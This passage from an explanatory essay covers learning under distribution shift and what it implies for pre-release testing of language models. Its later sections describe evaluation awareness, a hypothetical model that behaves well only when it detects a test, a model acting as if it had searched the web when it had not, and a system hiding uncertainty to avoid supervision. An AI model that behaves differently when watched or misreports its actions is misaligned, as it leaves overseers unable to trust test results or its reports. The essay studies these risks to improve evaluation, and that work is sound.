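Both averages on the right are small in September, so they are small in October too. Whenever the filter gives a wrong label, (p − f)² is at least 1, so the error under Q is at most the left side. If each average on the right is 0.5%, the error is at most 2%, plus a margin for the check. The gaps must be squared because the absolute difference between two polynomials isn't a polynomial.

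For decision trees of size s on uniform bits, the running time is n^O(log(s/α)), where n is the number of features. The general theorem's constants are much worse than those in the thirty-feature example. The theorem requires averages to match within α/(100·B²·n^(4k)), where B is the largest coefficient in the sandwiching polynomials. With n = 100, k = 2, α = 1% and B = 1, this tolerance is 10⁻²⁰, and checking it takes more than 10⁴⁰ messages. Estimating the distance from the uniform distribution would take about 10²⁸. The theorem needs fewer messages than estimating the distance once n is large enough, because for fixed k the number it needs grows as a power of n, while the number needed to estimate the distance grows exponentially.

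Some classes have no such shortcut. A rule is monotone if adding a feature can never turn spam into legitimate mail. Known algorithms learn monotone rules under the uniform distribution in roughly 2^√n time, but Klivans and colleagues prove that, for large n, every TDS learner for monotone rules needs at least 2^(0.04n) messages from one of the two months.

### Tolerating a small shift

A TDS learner must accept when there is no shift, but it may reject after a negligible one. Suppose a feature follows the standard normal distribution in September, so the average of its fourth power is 3. In October, one message in 10,000 has the value 20 instead. The total-variation distance between the two months is at most 0.0001, and a fixed filter's error rises by at most 0.01 percentage points. But the average of the fourth power rises to about 19, and a learner that compares such averages rejects the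 whole month.

Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) set a stricter requirement in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*. A tolerant TDS learner must accept whenever the total variation distance between the two input distributions is at most θ. Their learner limits how much larger the average of any squared low-degree polynomial may be in October than in September, but doesn't require averages to match. It sets aside messages that push an average over this limit, and accepts if there are few of them. In the example, it would set aside the one message in 10,000 and accept.

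If the learner accepts, the filter's error under Q is at most

a constant × λ + 2θ + α,

where λ is again the smallest sum of errors under P and Q that one rule in the class can achieve. The company chooses θ and doesn't have to know the true distance. With λ = 0, θ = 2% and α = 1%, an accepted filter has an error of at most 5%, however far apart the two months are. If they are within 2% of each other, the learner will accept.

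No tolerant learner that outputs a deterministic filter can guarantee an error below θ for rich classes. If the courier's notice makes up a share θ of October's mail, the learner must accept, and its filter mislabels every copy of the notice in one of the two possible worlds.

### Abstaining on single messages

Rejecting a whole month because of one new sender is wasteful. Goldwasser, Kalai, Kalai and Montasser introduced a finer alternative in 2020, called PQ learning. The learner again gets labelled mail from P and unlabelled mail from Q, but it outputs two functions: a filter and a selector, which decides whether the filter answers or abstains. With probability at least 1 − δ,

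- the filter answers and is wrong on at most a share α of the mail from Q, and
- the selector abstains on at most a share r of the mail from P.

Abstention is an event, so the selector abstains on at most a share r + TV of October's mail. The company can measure the actual abstention rate without labels. If r is 2% and the selector abstains on 12% of October's mail, the TV distance between the months is at least 10%, ignoring sampling error.

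The accuracy promise limits wrong answers as a share of all mail, including mail the selector abstains on. If α is 1% and the selector abstains on 90% of October's mail, up to 10% of its answers can be wrong.

The limit on abstentions under P doesn't protect small groups either. If Welsh messages make up 2% of September's mail, a selector with r = 2% may refuse all of them. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that refusing to predict can be unfair when the refused inputs overlap heavily with minority groups.

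A PQ learner also yields a tolerant TDS learner. The company rejects the month's data if the selector abstains on more than about r + θ of it, and otherwise uses the filter on all of it. The filter's error is then at most about α + r + θ, even if it is wrong on every example where the selector abstained.

PQ learning is believed to be computationally infeasible, even for simple rules, if the learner must work for every training distribution P. For rules that require several features at once, it is at least as hard as learning DNF formulas. Goel and colleagues gave the first efficient algorithms for standard training distributions such as the Gaussian, but these algorithms need sandwiching polynomials with a small squared gap, and the best known ones for DNF formulas have a very high degree.

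### Iterative Chow Filtering

Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, showed that a small average gap is enough, without squaring. Their algorithm first trains a filter on September's labelled mail. It then builds the selector from unlabelled samples of both months, using a number R > 1 that controls how selective it is:

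1. Discard October messages on which some suitable low-degree polynomial takes an extreme value.
2. Among the messages that the filter calls spam, search for a low-degree polynomial whose average size is small in September but whose average over the remaining October mail is more than about R times as large. Do the same for the messages that the filter calls legitimate.
3. If there is no such polynomial, stop. Otherwise, find a threshold such that messages on which the polynomial exceeds it are at least R times as common in the remaining October mail as in September.
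4. Discard those messages and repeat from step 2.

The finished selector abstains on any message that one of these rules would discard. The process must end because every round removes at least a fixed share of the original October sample.

Suppose the filter blocks nothing, and half of October's mail consists of messages that contain five particular features but otherwise look like September's. Messages with all five features rise from 3.1% to 51.6% of the mail, so they become 16.5 times as common. With R = 10, the algorithm finds a violation and starts discarding messages, but with R = 20 it keeps everything, because nothing has become 20 times as common. The algorithm enforces a version of the earlier density-ratio bound by discarding messages that break it.

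The "Chow" in the name refers to averages of polynomials weighted by the filter's own output. They help because a mistake is either a legitimate message that the filter calls spam or spam that it calls legitimate. The proof handles spam that the filter calls legitimate as follows, now writing spam as 1 and legitimate mail as 0:

1. The upper polynomial is at least 1 on every spam message and never negative. The share of these mistakes among October's answered mail is therefore at most the polynomial's average over the answered messages that the filter calls legitimate, counting all other messages as 0.
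2. When the algorithm stops, that average is at most R times its September value, plus a small margin.
3. In September, the upper polynomial exceeds the true rule only by the small gap, on average. Its September value is therefore at most the filter's September mistakes of this kind plus the gap.

The other kind of mistake works the same way with the lower polynomial. If λ_P and λ_Q are the errors under P and Q of the rule that achieves λ, the two parts together give

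wrong answers under Q ≤ λ_Q + R × (λ_P + filter's error under P) + α.

The weaker requirement on the gap makes some running times much shorter, at least in theory. These figures are for a fixed error and abstention rate:

| Concept class | Inputs under P | Best earlier PQ algorithm | Iterative Chow Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNF formulas of size s | Uniform bits | about n^√s | n^O(log² s) |
| Sign of a quadratic polynomial | Uniform bits | 2^O(n) | polynomial in n |
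| Functions of a fixed number of linear rules | Isotropic log-concave (includes the standard Gaussian) | none | polynomial in n |

The method is still impractical for email. For a DNF formula of size s = 10⁸, the old exponent, √s, is 10,000 and the new one, (ln s)², is about 340. At size 1,000 they are 32 and 48, so the new exponent isn't smaller unless the hidden constants are favourable. For quadratic polynomials, the required degree grows like 1/(αr)⁹. If α and r are both 10%, that is 10¹⁸, and the running time is n raised to a power of this order.

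### Choosing R

A larger R makes the selector abstain less but weakens the limit on wrong answers. To compare the two effects, we need the conditions for each bound:

- **Abstentions under P.** R must be above 1, the samples must be large enough, and P must be hypercontractive, which means that low-degree polynomials rarely take values far above their average size. Gaussians and distributions of independent bits satisfy this. Q and the filter can be anything.
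- **Wrong answers under Q.** In addition, the best common rule must have sandwiching polynomials with an average gap of at most α/(4R) under P. The algorithm's own accuracy parameter, ε′, must also be well below α/R.

Under the first set of conditions, the appendix of Chandrasekaran and colleagues shows that

abstentions under P ≤ the smaller of (1 + ε′)/R and (TV + ε′)/(R − 1).

This derivation ignores ε′. Let x be the share of September's mail that the selector refuses. Every rule discards at least R times as much October mail as September mail, so x is at most 1/R times the share refused in October. The October share is at most 1, so x ≤ 1/R. It is also at most x + TV, so x ≤ (x + TV)/R, which rearranges to x ≤ TV/(R − 1).

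Suppose λ = 0, the filter's error under P is 0.5%, α is 1% and ε′ is 0.001%.

| R | Limit on wrong answers under Q, for any shift | Limit on abstentions under P if TV = 2% | Limit on abstentions under P if TV = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 50% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 0.5% | 12.5% |
| 11 | 6.5% | 0.2% | 5.0% |
| 21 | 11.5% | 0.1% | 2.5% |

If the company knew that the distance was 2%, it would gain little from abstaining. The bound for fixed models limits the filter's error to 2.5% when it answers everything. At R = 2, the limit on wrong answers is 2.0%, but the selector may refuse up to 4% of October's mail. At R = 5, the limit on wrong answers is above 2.5%.

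The selector is useful when the shift is large or unknown. At a distance of 50%, the bound for fixed models allows an error of up to 50.5%. With R = 5, the limit on wrong answers stays at 3.5%, although the selector may abstain on up to 62.5% of October's mail.

The company doesn't have to rely on the abstention bound, because it can measure the abstention rate by running the finished selector on fresh unlabelled mail from either month. It can't count wrong answers under Q this way, because that would require labels. This favours a small R, as long as the measured abstention rate is acceptable. A small R also takes less computation. For linear rules, the required degree grows roughly with R², so raising R from 2 to 20 makes the degree about 100 times as high.

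The same algorithm gives a tolerant TDS learner with explicit constants. Its error on acceptance is at most

λ_Q + R × (λ_P + opt) + θ × R/(R − 1) + α,

where opt is the lowest error under P in the class. When λ is 0, opt is 0 too, and a large R brings the shift term close to θ, the lower limit from the courier example. With θ = 2% and R = 11, it is 2.2%, compared with 4% in the bound of Goel and colleagues. With imperfect labels, the best choice is R = 1 + √(θ/c), where c is λ_P + opt. If c and θ are both 1%, R should be 2, and the two middle terms add up to 4%.

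### The square-root limit

With perfect labels, the company can make a large R harmless by using more training data to lower the filter's error under P. It can't do this when even the best common rule contradicts some of September's labels. If the selector may abstain on a share r of September's mail, R has to be about 1/r, and λ_P adds λ_P/r to the limit on wrong answers. Setting r to √λ_P makes the abstention share and the added error both equal √λ_P.

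Goldwasser and colleagues showed that this can't be improved in general. There are simple cases in which every PQ learner has an error or an abstention rate of at least a constant times √λ_P. The following example shows how this happens:

- Newsletters make up 10% of September's mail and all of October's. They come in 100 equally common kinds.
- The class contains every labelling of these kinds. Ten kinds, chosen at random, have the opposite label in October.
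- The October rule therefore contradicts 1% of September's labels, so λ_P is 1% and λ_Q is 0.

The learner can't tell which ten kinds changed. If it answers everything, its best policy is to follow September's labels, and 10% of its October answers are wrong. If it refuses all newsletters, it makes no mistakes in October but abstains on 10% of September's mail. If it refuses half of the kinds, it averages 5% wrong answers in October and 5% abstentions in September. Whatever it does, its October error rate and September abstention rate add up to at least 10% on average, which is the square root of 1%.

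TDS learning avoids this limit because the learner can reject a badly shifted month outright instead of making predictions on part of it. Goel and colleagues therefore run their outlier removal directly, without a PQ learner, and get an error proportional to λ rather than √λ.

### Answering only where every fitting rule agrees

If one fixed rule from the class labels all the data, a model can sometimes guarantee that an individual answer is correct. It answers only when every rule in the class that fits the training data gives the same label. The true rule is among them, so the answer is correct under any Q. Balcan, Hanneke, Pukdee and Sharma develop this idea in *Reliable Learning in Challenging Environments* (2023). In their robustly-reliable version, each answer also comes with a radius, and the answer remains correct if an attacker has moved the input by less than that radius.

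Suppose each message has two numerical scores, and a straight line through the origin separates spam from legitimate mail. If the training data determine the line's direction to within one degree, the rules that fit the data disagree only in two opposite wedges of two degrees each, and the model abstains there. If messages are spread evenly over all directions, the wedges contain 4/360, or 1.1%, of September's mail. The model makes no mistakes on the rest, and it needs no unlabelled October mail.

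This works much less well when many different rules fit the data. In the example with thirty features, almost every message contains at least thirty of the 100 features, so some rule that fits the data would label it spam. A model that requires agreement would therefore abstain on nearly all of September's mail, even though a filter that blocks nothing would be almost perfect on it. Lines that don't pass through the origin create the same problem in high dimensions when nearly all training labels are the same. Klivans and colleagues therefore use agreement when the data contain enough of both labels, and otherwise use averages to certify the filter that always gives the more common label.

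### Neural networks

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends TDS learning to models that predict numbers. It measures loss as the square root of the mean squared error. If the learner accepts, its loss under Q is at most opt + λ + α, with opt and λ now defined by this loss.

Their networks change smoothly with the input, so the proof can replace the two sandwiching polynomials with one polynomial that stays close to the network inside a ball around the origin. If the training inputs can lie outside the ball, the learner checks that October's inputs rarely take extreme values. It also compares how much the polynomial features vary in the two months.

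For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units and bounded training inputs, the running time is polynomial in all parameters. For deeper networks with general smooth units, the exponent doubles with each layer and grows as 1/α. The theorem also requires a bound on the size of October's labels, because squared error is unbounded. Acceptance is guaranteed only when the two input distributions are identical, so the learner isn't tolerant.

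### When labels change and inputs don't

In the earlier example, the company reclassified half of its newsletters, 15% of all mail, while the mail itself stayed the same. Every method in this section then receives the same data it would have received without the reclassification.

| Method | What it does in October | What happens to its guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| TDS learning | Accepts, with probability at least 1 − δ | The bound is 32λ + α, and 32λ is 480% |
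| Tolerant TDS learning with Iterative Chow Filtering | Accepts, with probability at least 1 − δ | λ_Q rises to 15% |
| PQ learning with Iterative Chow Filtering | Abstains on at most ε′/(R − 1) of September's mail, and so of October's | λ_Q rises to 15% |
| TDS learning for neural networks | Accepts, with probability at least 1 − δ | λ rises to √0.15, or about 0.39 |
| Answering only where fitting rules agree | Gives the same answers as before | Its assumption of one unchanging rule is false |

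The bounds that contain λ still hold, but the company can't see that they have risen. If it assumes that λ is still 0, it will certify an error rate of at most a few per cent for a filter that is wrong 15% of the time.

No test on unlabelled mail can fix this. Klivans and colleagues prove it by comparing a case where October's labels match September's with a case where every label is reversed. The learner must accept when nothing has changed, and because the inputs are the same in both cases, it also accepts when every label is reversed. They conclude that a TDS learner's error bound must grow at least in proportion to λ.

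They describe this construction as contrived, and a complete reversal is, but similar, smaller changes are common. For example, a fraudster can copy a courier's genuine notices word for word and send the copies at the same rate as the notices they replace. Only labels can reveal such changes, though a few can be enough if the change is large. A random sample of 20 October messages has a 96% chance of including at least one from the reclassified 15%, and the September filter will get that message wrong.

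## What the bounds mean for testing AI systems before deployment

A company tests a language model before release to learn how it will behave with real users. Here the tests are draws from P, real use is draws from Q, and an error is any response the company would count as a failure. The bound for fixed models still applies, but it is useful only if P and Q are close, and recent measurements suggest that they are usually far apart.

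### How well a model can tell tests from real use

Any detector that can tell tests from real use gives a lower bound on the total-variation distance between them, as in the earlier guessing game. Language models are good detectors. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and they study it mainly because a model that recognises a test might behave differently in it. The bound holds whether or not the tested model ever does so.

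In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), separate copies of GPT-5.2 judged whether GPT-5.2 transcripts came from tests or real use. They labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of conventional tests as evaluations, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The total variation distance is at least the difference between these rates, which is 0.935, ignoring sampling error. If the failure rate in these tests were 0.1%, the certified upper bound on the failure rate in real use would therefore be at least 93.6%.

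Most of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The tests ranged from competition mathematics and coding to scenarios designed to elicit scheming. The real conversations did not include any from business customers, temporary chats, chats with file attachments, or traffic from other companies' software, so the figure applies only to these tests and this part of ChatGPT's use.

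### From an AUC to a distance

Most studies of evaluation awareness instead report an AUC (also written AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "looks like a test" score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

We can turn an AUC of A into a lower bound on the distance with an inequality that Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, state for a different problem, telling machine-written text from human writing:

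1. Choose a score above which the detector calls a transcript a test. Let x be the share of real transcripts above it. The share of test transcripts above it is then at most x + TV, and never more than 1.
2. The AUC is the average of this second share as x runs from 0 to 1. Averaging the limit gives A ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.
3. The right side equals 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, so

TV ≥ 1 − √(2 − 2A).

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured AUCs for 12 models on 746 transcripts. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five questions about it, such as whether it came from a benchmark or a production setting. The score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The paper doesn't convert these AUCs into distances, so the last column below is a new calculation from them.

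| Model acting as detector | AUC | Total variation distance is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.89 | 0.53 |

The three rows describe similar gaps between tests and use, since most of the transcripts were the same for every model and a better detector finds more of the distance that is there. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model tested had the highest AUC. The bound also holds if a model answered dishonestly or the wording of a question nudged it towards "test", because its scores would still be one way of separating the transcripts, and the inequality applies to every such way.

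Sampling error matters more. With 746 independent transcripts, an AUC of 0.83 has a margin of error of about 0.03 at 95% confidence. At the bottom of that range, 0.80, the lower bound on total variation distance is 0.37 instead of 0.42. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) starts from any fixed classifier and develops lower bounds that account for finite samples directly.

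It's less clear what the two sets of transcripts represent. The tests came from 29 benchmarks. The real transcripts came from public sources, including coding sessions that users donated and chats scraped from the web, and Li and colleagues say this pool is unlikely to match any provider's actual traffic. Their selection of transcripts also created some of the distance. The model worked as an agent, using tools over many steps, in 44% of the real transcripts but only 24% of the tests. That difference, which another selection could have removed, is enough by itself to make the distance at least 0.20.

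The 0.42 figure describes only one collection of transcripts. The OpenAI figure is better evidence about deployment because it comes from real traffic. Both are far above the radii of 1% or 2% at which the earlier certificates were informative.

### What a large distance does to a test result

A large distance doesn't show that a test result is wrong. Companies often fill tests with difficult or adversarial cases on purpose, so a model may fail less often in ordinary use. But a large distance also allows a model to fail far more often in use. A model that behaved well whenever the OpenAI detector classified a transcript as a test, and badly otherwise, would fail in at most 1.1% of the tests but in 94.6% of real conversations.

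This resembles the learner with a hidden trigger, except that the trigger is now in the finished model. Nothing suggests that GPT-5.2 behaves this way. In real conversations, each of the nine kinds of disallowed content in the main comparison appeared in fewer than 0.1% of responses. However, the model's reasoning appears to differ between testing and production. Williams and colleagues found reasoning about the oversight process in 62% to 76% of runs in the alignment tests and in 0.12% of production conversations.

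When a prompt looks like a test, a company can't assume that the model's answer will mention it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal signals of six open-weight models. It took the average difference between the signals for prompts that began "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", and scored new prompts along that direction. At each model's best layer, the scores separated benchmark questions from real user prompts with an AUC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to 1,000 test prompts contained no sign of awareness, and the score hardly predicted which answers did contain one. The benchmark questions and user prompts also differed in subject, so some of the separation may reflect topic.

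The problem has already affected at least one safety assessment. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

### Testing on conversations that users have already had

The obvious remedy is to choose a P that is closer to Q. Williams and colleagues do this by simulating deployment:

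1. Take a random sample of real conversations with an earlier model, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Let the new model write the next response.
3. Grade the responses for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad responses is the forecast.
4. After release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare.

The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. In the simulations, the detector's rate of "evaluation" verdicts was within a factor of 2.6 of its rate on production traffic, so it was at most 14%, and the gap with production fell from 93.5 percentage points to less than 9. This is encouraging, but it doesn't put an upper limit on the total-variation distance between simulated and production traffic.

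The simulation's forecasts were better than those from a conventional test set of prompts that had caused failures before. When the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, and the test set did so in 7. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

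A forecast about rare behaviour can be badly wrong even when simulated and real conversations are very close in total variation, as the largest error for GPT-5.4 shows. The model sometimes used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted this in 1.7 of 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The difference is 0.034 percentage points, which a total variation distance of 0.00034 is enough to allow, and nobody could confirm that the two distributions are that close.

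In this case, the main cause appears to have been a mismatch between the simulated software environment and the real one. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues state that their forecasts assume future conversations will resemble the sampled ones, and they warn against reading the results as evidence of robustness when a model gains new abilities to act.

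Agents are harder to simulate because a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and live systems. Running an untested model on those systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools, giving it access to the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of past tool calls. A GPT-5.4 judge then saw a real and a simulated continuation side by side. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% when the simulating model lacked the extra information.

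Other attempts have had mixed results. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) compared artificial test runs with real runs of the same tasks. One of its methods made the tests clearly more realistic for Claude Opus 4.8 but not for the other models.

### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Even a perfect simulation misses most failures that are very rare. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a million simulated conversations have only about a 10% chance of containing an example.

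Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from tests in which none occurred. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that got a safe answer may still have a small probability of getting a dangerous one. They call this the query's elicitation probability, p. The method estimates p for every test query and extrapolates from the ten highest values. According to their model of the tail of the distribution, −ln(p) for the highest p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

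For example, suppose one test query in 100 has a p of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 0.1%. Then −ln(p) has fallen by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. Two more falls of a quarter bring it to 3.89, or a p of about 2%. The company should therefore expect the most dangerous of 100,000 queries to succeed about once in 50 attempts.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small random subsets and checked them against larger ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sizes, the method underestimated the risk of the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the data.

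These checks compare subsets of the same set of queries. Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that tests and deployment share one distribution, and a tiny shift can invalidate the forecast. Suppose one deployment query in 10,000 is of a new kind that always gets a dangerous answer. The total variation distance is at most 0.0001, but 100,000 queries will almost certainly include some of the new kind, about ten on average, and the worst-case p is then 100% instead of 2%. By the coupling argument, a forecast about n queries is safe only if the radius is well below 1/n. The experiments also covered only attackers who don't adapt.

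Newer methods can estimate the probabilities of rarer events with fewer samples, but they don't remove this assumption. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the probability of a harmful answer to a single query. It samples from an altered, less safe version of the model and reweights the results to correct for the alteration. With 500 samples, it can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000, where ordinary sampling would have a 5% chance of producing even one harmful answer. Because the estimate is for a single query, it doesn't depend on which queries users send, but it also can't give a failure rate for deployment.

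In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) average over prompts, which they generate by turning random numbers into words. Their method moves towards extreme behaviour in stages and multiplies the probabilities of the stages, so three stages of 10% each give 0.1%. As few as 200 evaluations were enough to estimate how often a model produces extremely long answers. But the results varied substantially with how the prompts were generated, and Eshra and colleagues present them "not as estimates of deployment prevalence" but as measures for comparing models under fixed conditions.

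### When one failure is too many

A low average failure rate on the training distribution is not enough if a single failure could cause irreversible damage. Some AI safety researchers therefore want assurance that a system will not fail catastrophically on any input. The bounds support their concern. Even if a million tests without a failure indicate a very low expected loss, a total-variation shift of 0.001 can add far more.

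Those who think such assurance is achievable accept that a system may perform badly in unfamiliar situations. They hope for assurance against a different failure, in which a system competently pursues a goal that nobody intended. They argue that a model becomes competent only through its training data, so whatever makes it competent at something harmful must also be active on ordinary inputs, where people can look for it. If they are right, studying a model's internal workings under P can provide evidence about its behaviour under Q that its answers under P don't. The lower bounds for learners don't exclude this, because they are proved under the assumption that nobody can get information about the disputed inputs.

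There are three main proposals for how to get there, and each has a serious weakness.

A developer can use another system to search for inputs that make the model cause a catastrophe, then train the model on whatever it finds. But the search has to find every kind of failure, because any kind it misses could still occur after deployment. If each new kind takes twice as long to find as the one before, a search a million times as long finds only about 20 more kinds.

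A proof that a system never behaves catastrophically on any input would make the distance between P and Q irrelevant. Such proofs are extremely hard for large networks, although developers could train a system to be easier to verify and prove only properties that it satisfies by a wide margin. A more basic problem is that someone has to define "catastrophic" precisely. Supporters suggest using a slow but trustworthy model of human judgement as the definition. Critics reply that a proof could require running this model an enormous number of times, and that the model would have to be right about unfamiliar situations. A guarantee about effects in the outside world also needs a correct description of that world, so distribution shift could still make the proof's assumptions false.

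Researchers may come to understand a model's internal workings well enough to recognise harmful plans, but they can't be sure that their tools reveal all of them. If developers repeatedly train away the failures they find, the model may be left with only failures that they can't detect.

I find the critics more convincing on guarantees. These methods are worth using because they can find failures that ordinary tests miss, but a search that finds nothing doesn't establish a worst-case bound.

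### Asking for help

Another approach is to plan for unfamiliar inputs, for which the training data may not determine the right action. Suppose a robot has learned to make coffee on worktops that were always clear, and one day there is a vase in the way. Its training data doesn't indicate whether breaking the vase is good, bad or unimportant. Like the learner faced with the courier's notice, the robot can avoid a forced error by abstaining, in this case by asking someone or doing nothing.

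Two algorithms have formal guarantees for this setting. The first asks a mentor for help to avoid catastrophic errors. Over time its performance provably approaches the mentor's, while the share of steps on which it asks falls to zero. Its guarantee doesn't rely on the usual assumption that an agent can recover from any mistake, but it covers only the long run. An agent that asked 1,000 times in its first million steps and 10,000 times in its first 100 million would be on course to satisfy it, so a company can't use the result to work out how many people it needs in the first month. The second algorithm works without a mentor if the agent has a safe fallback, such as doing nothing, but its guarantee needs stronger assumptions.

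In practice, recognising when to ask for help is the difficult part. In one video game, agents learned to collect a coin that was always next to the right-hand wall. When the coin was elsewhere, sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did not detect the problem. A simple rule of asking for help after a long time on an unsolved level worked better. For language-model agents, an instruction to quit whenever they couldn't rule out harm raised average safety by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03.

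A system that pursues the wrong goal might hide its uncertainty to avoid supervision. Advocates of having systems ask for help therefore see this as a behavior to build in during training, not as a way to catch a finished system that is already working against its users.

It also works only if unfamiliar inputs are fairly uncommon. If a model handed a conversation to a person whenever it didn't look like one of OpenAI's conventional tests, the model would hand over about 95% of the sampled ChatGPT conversations.
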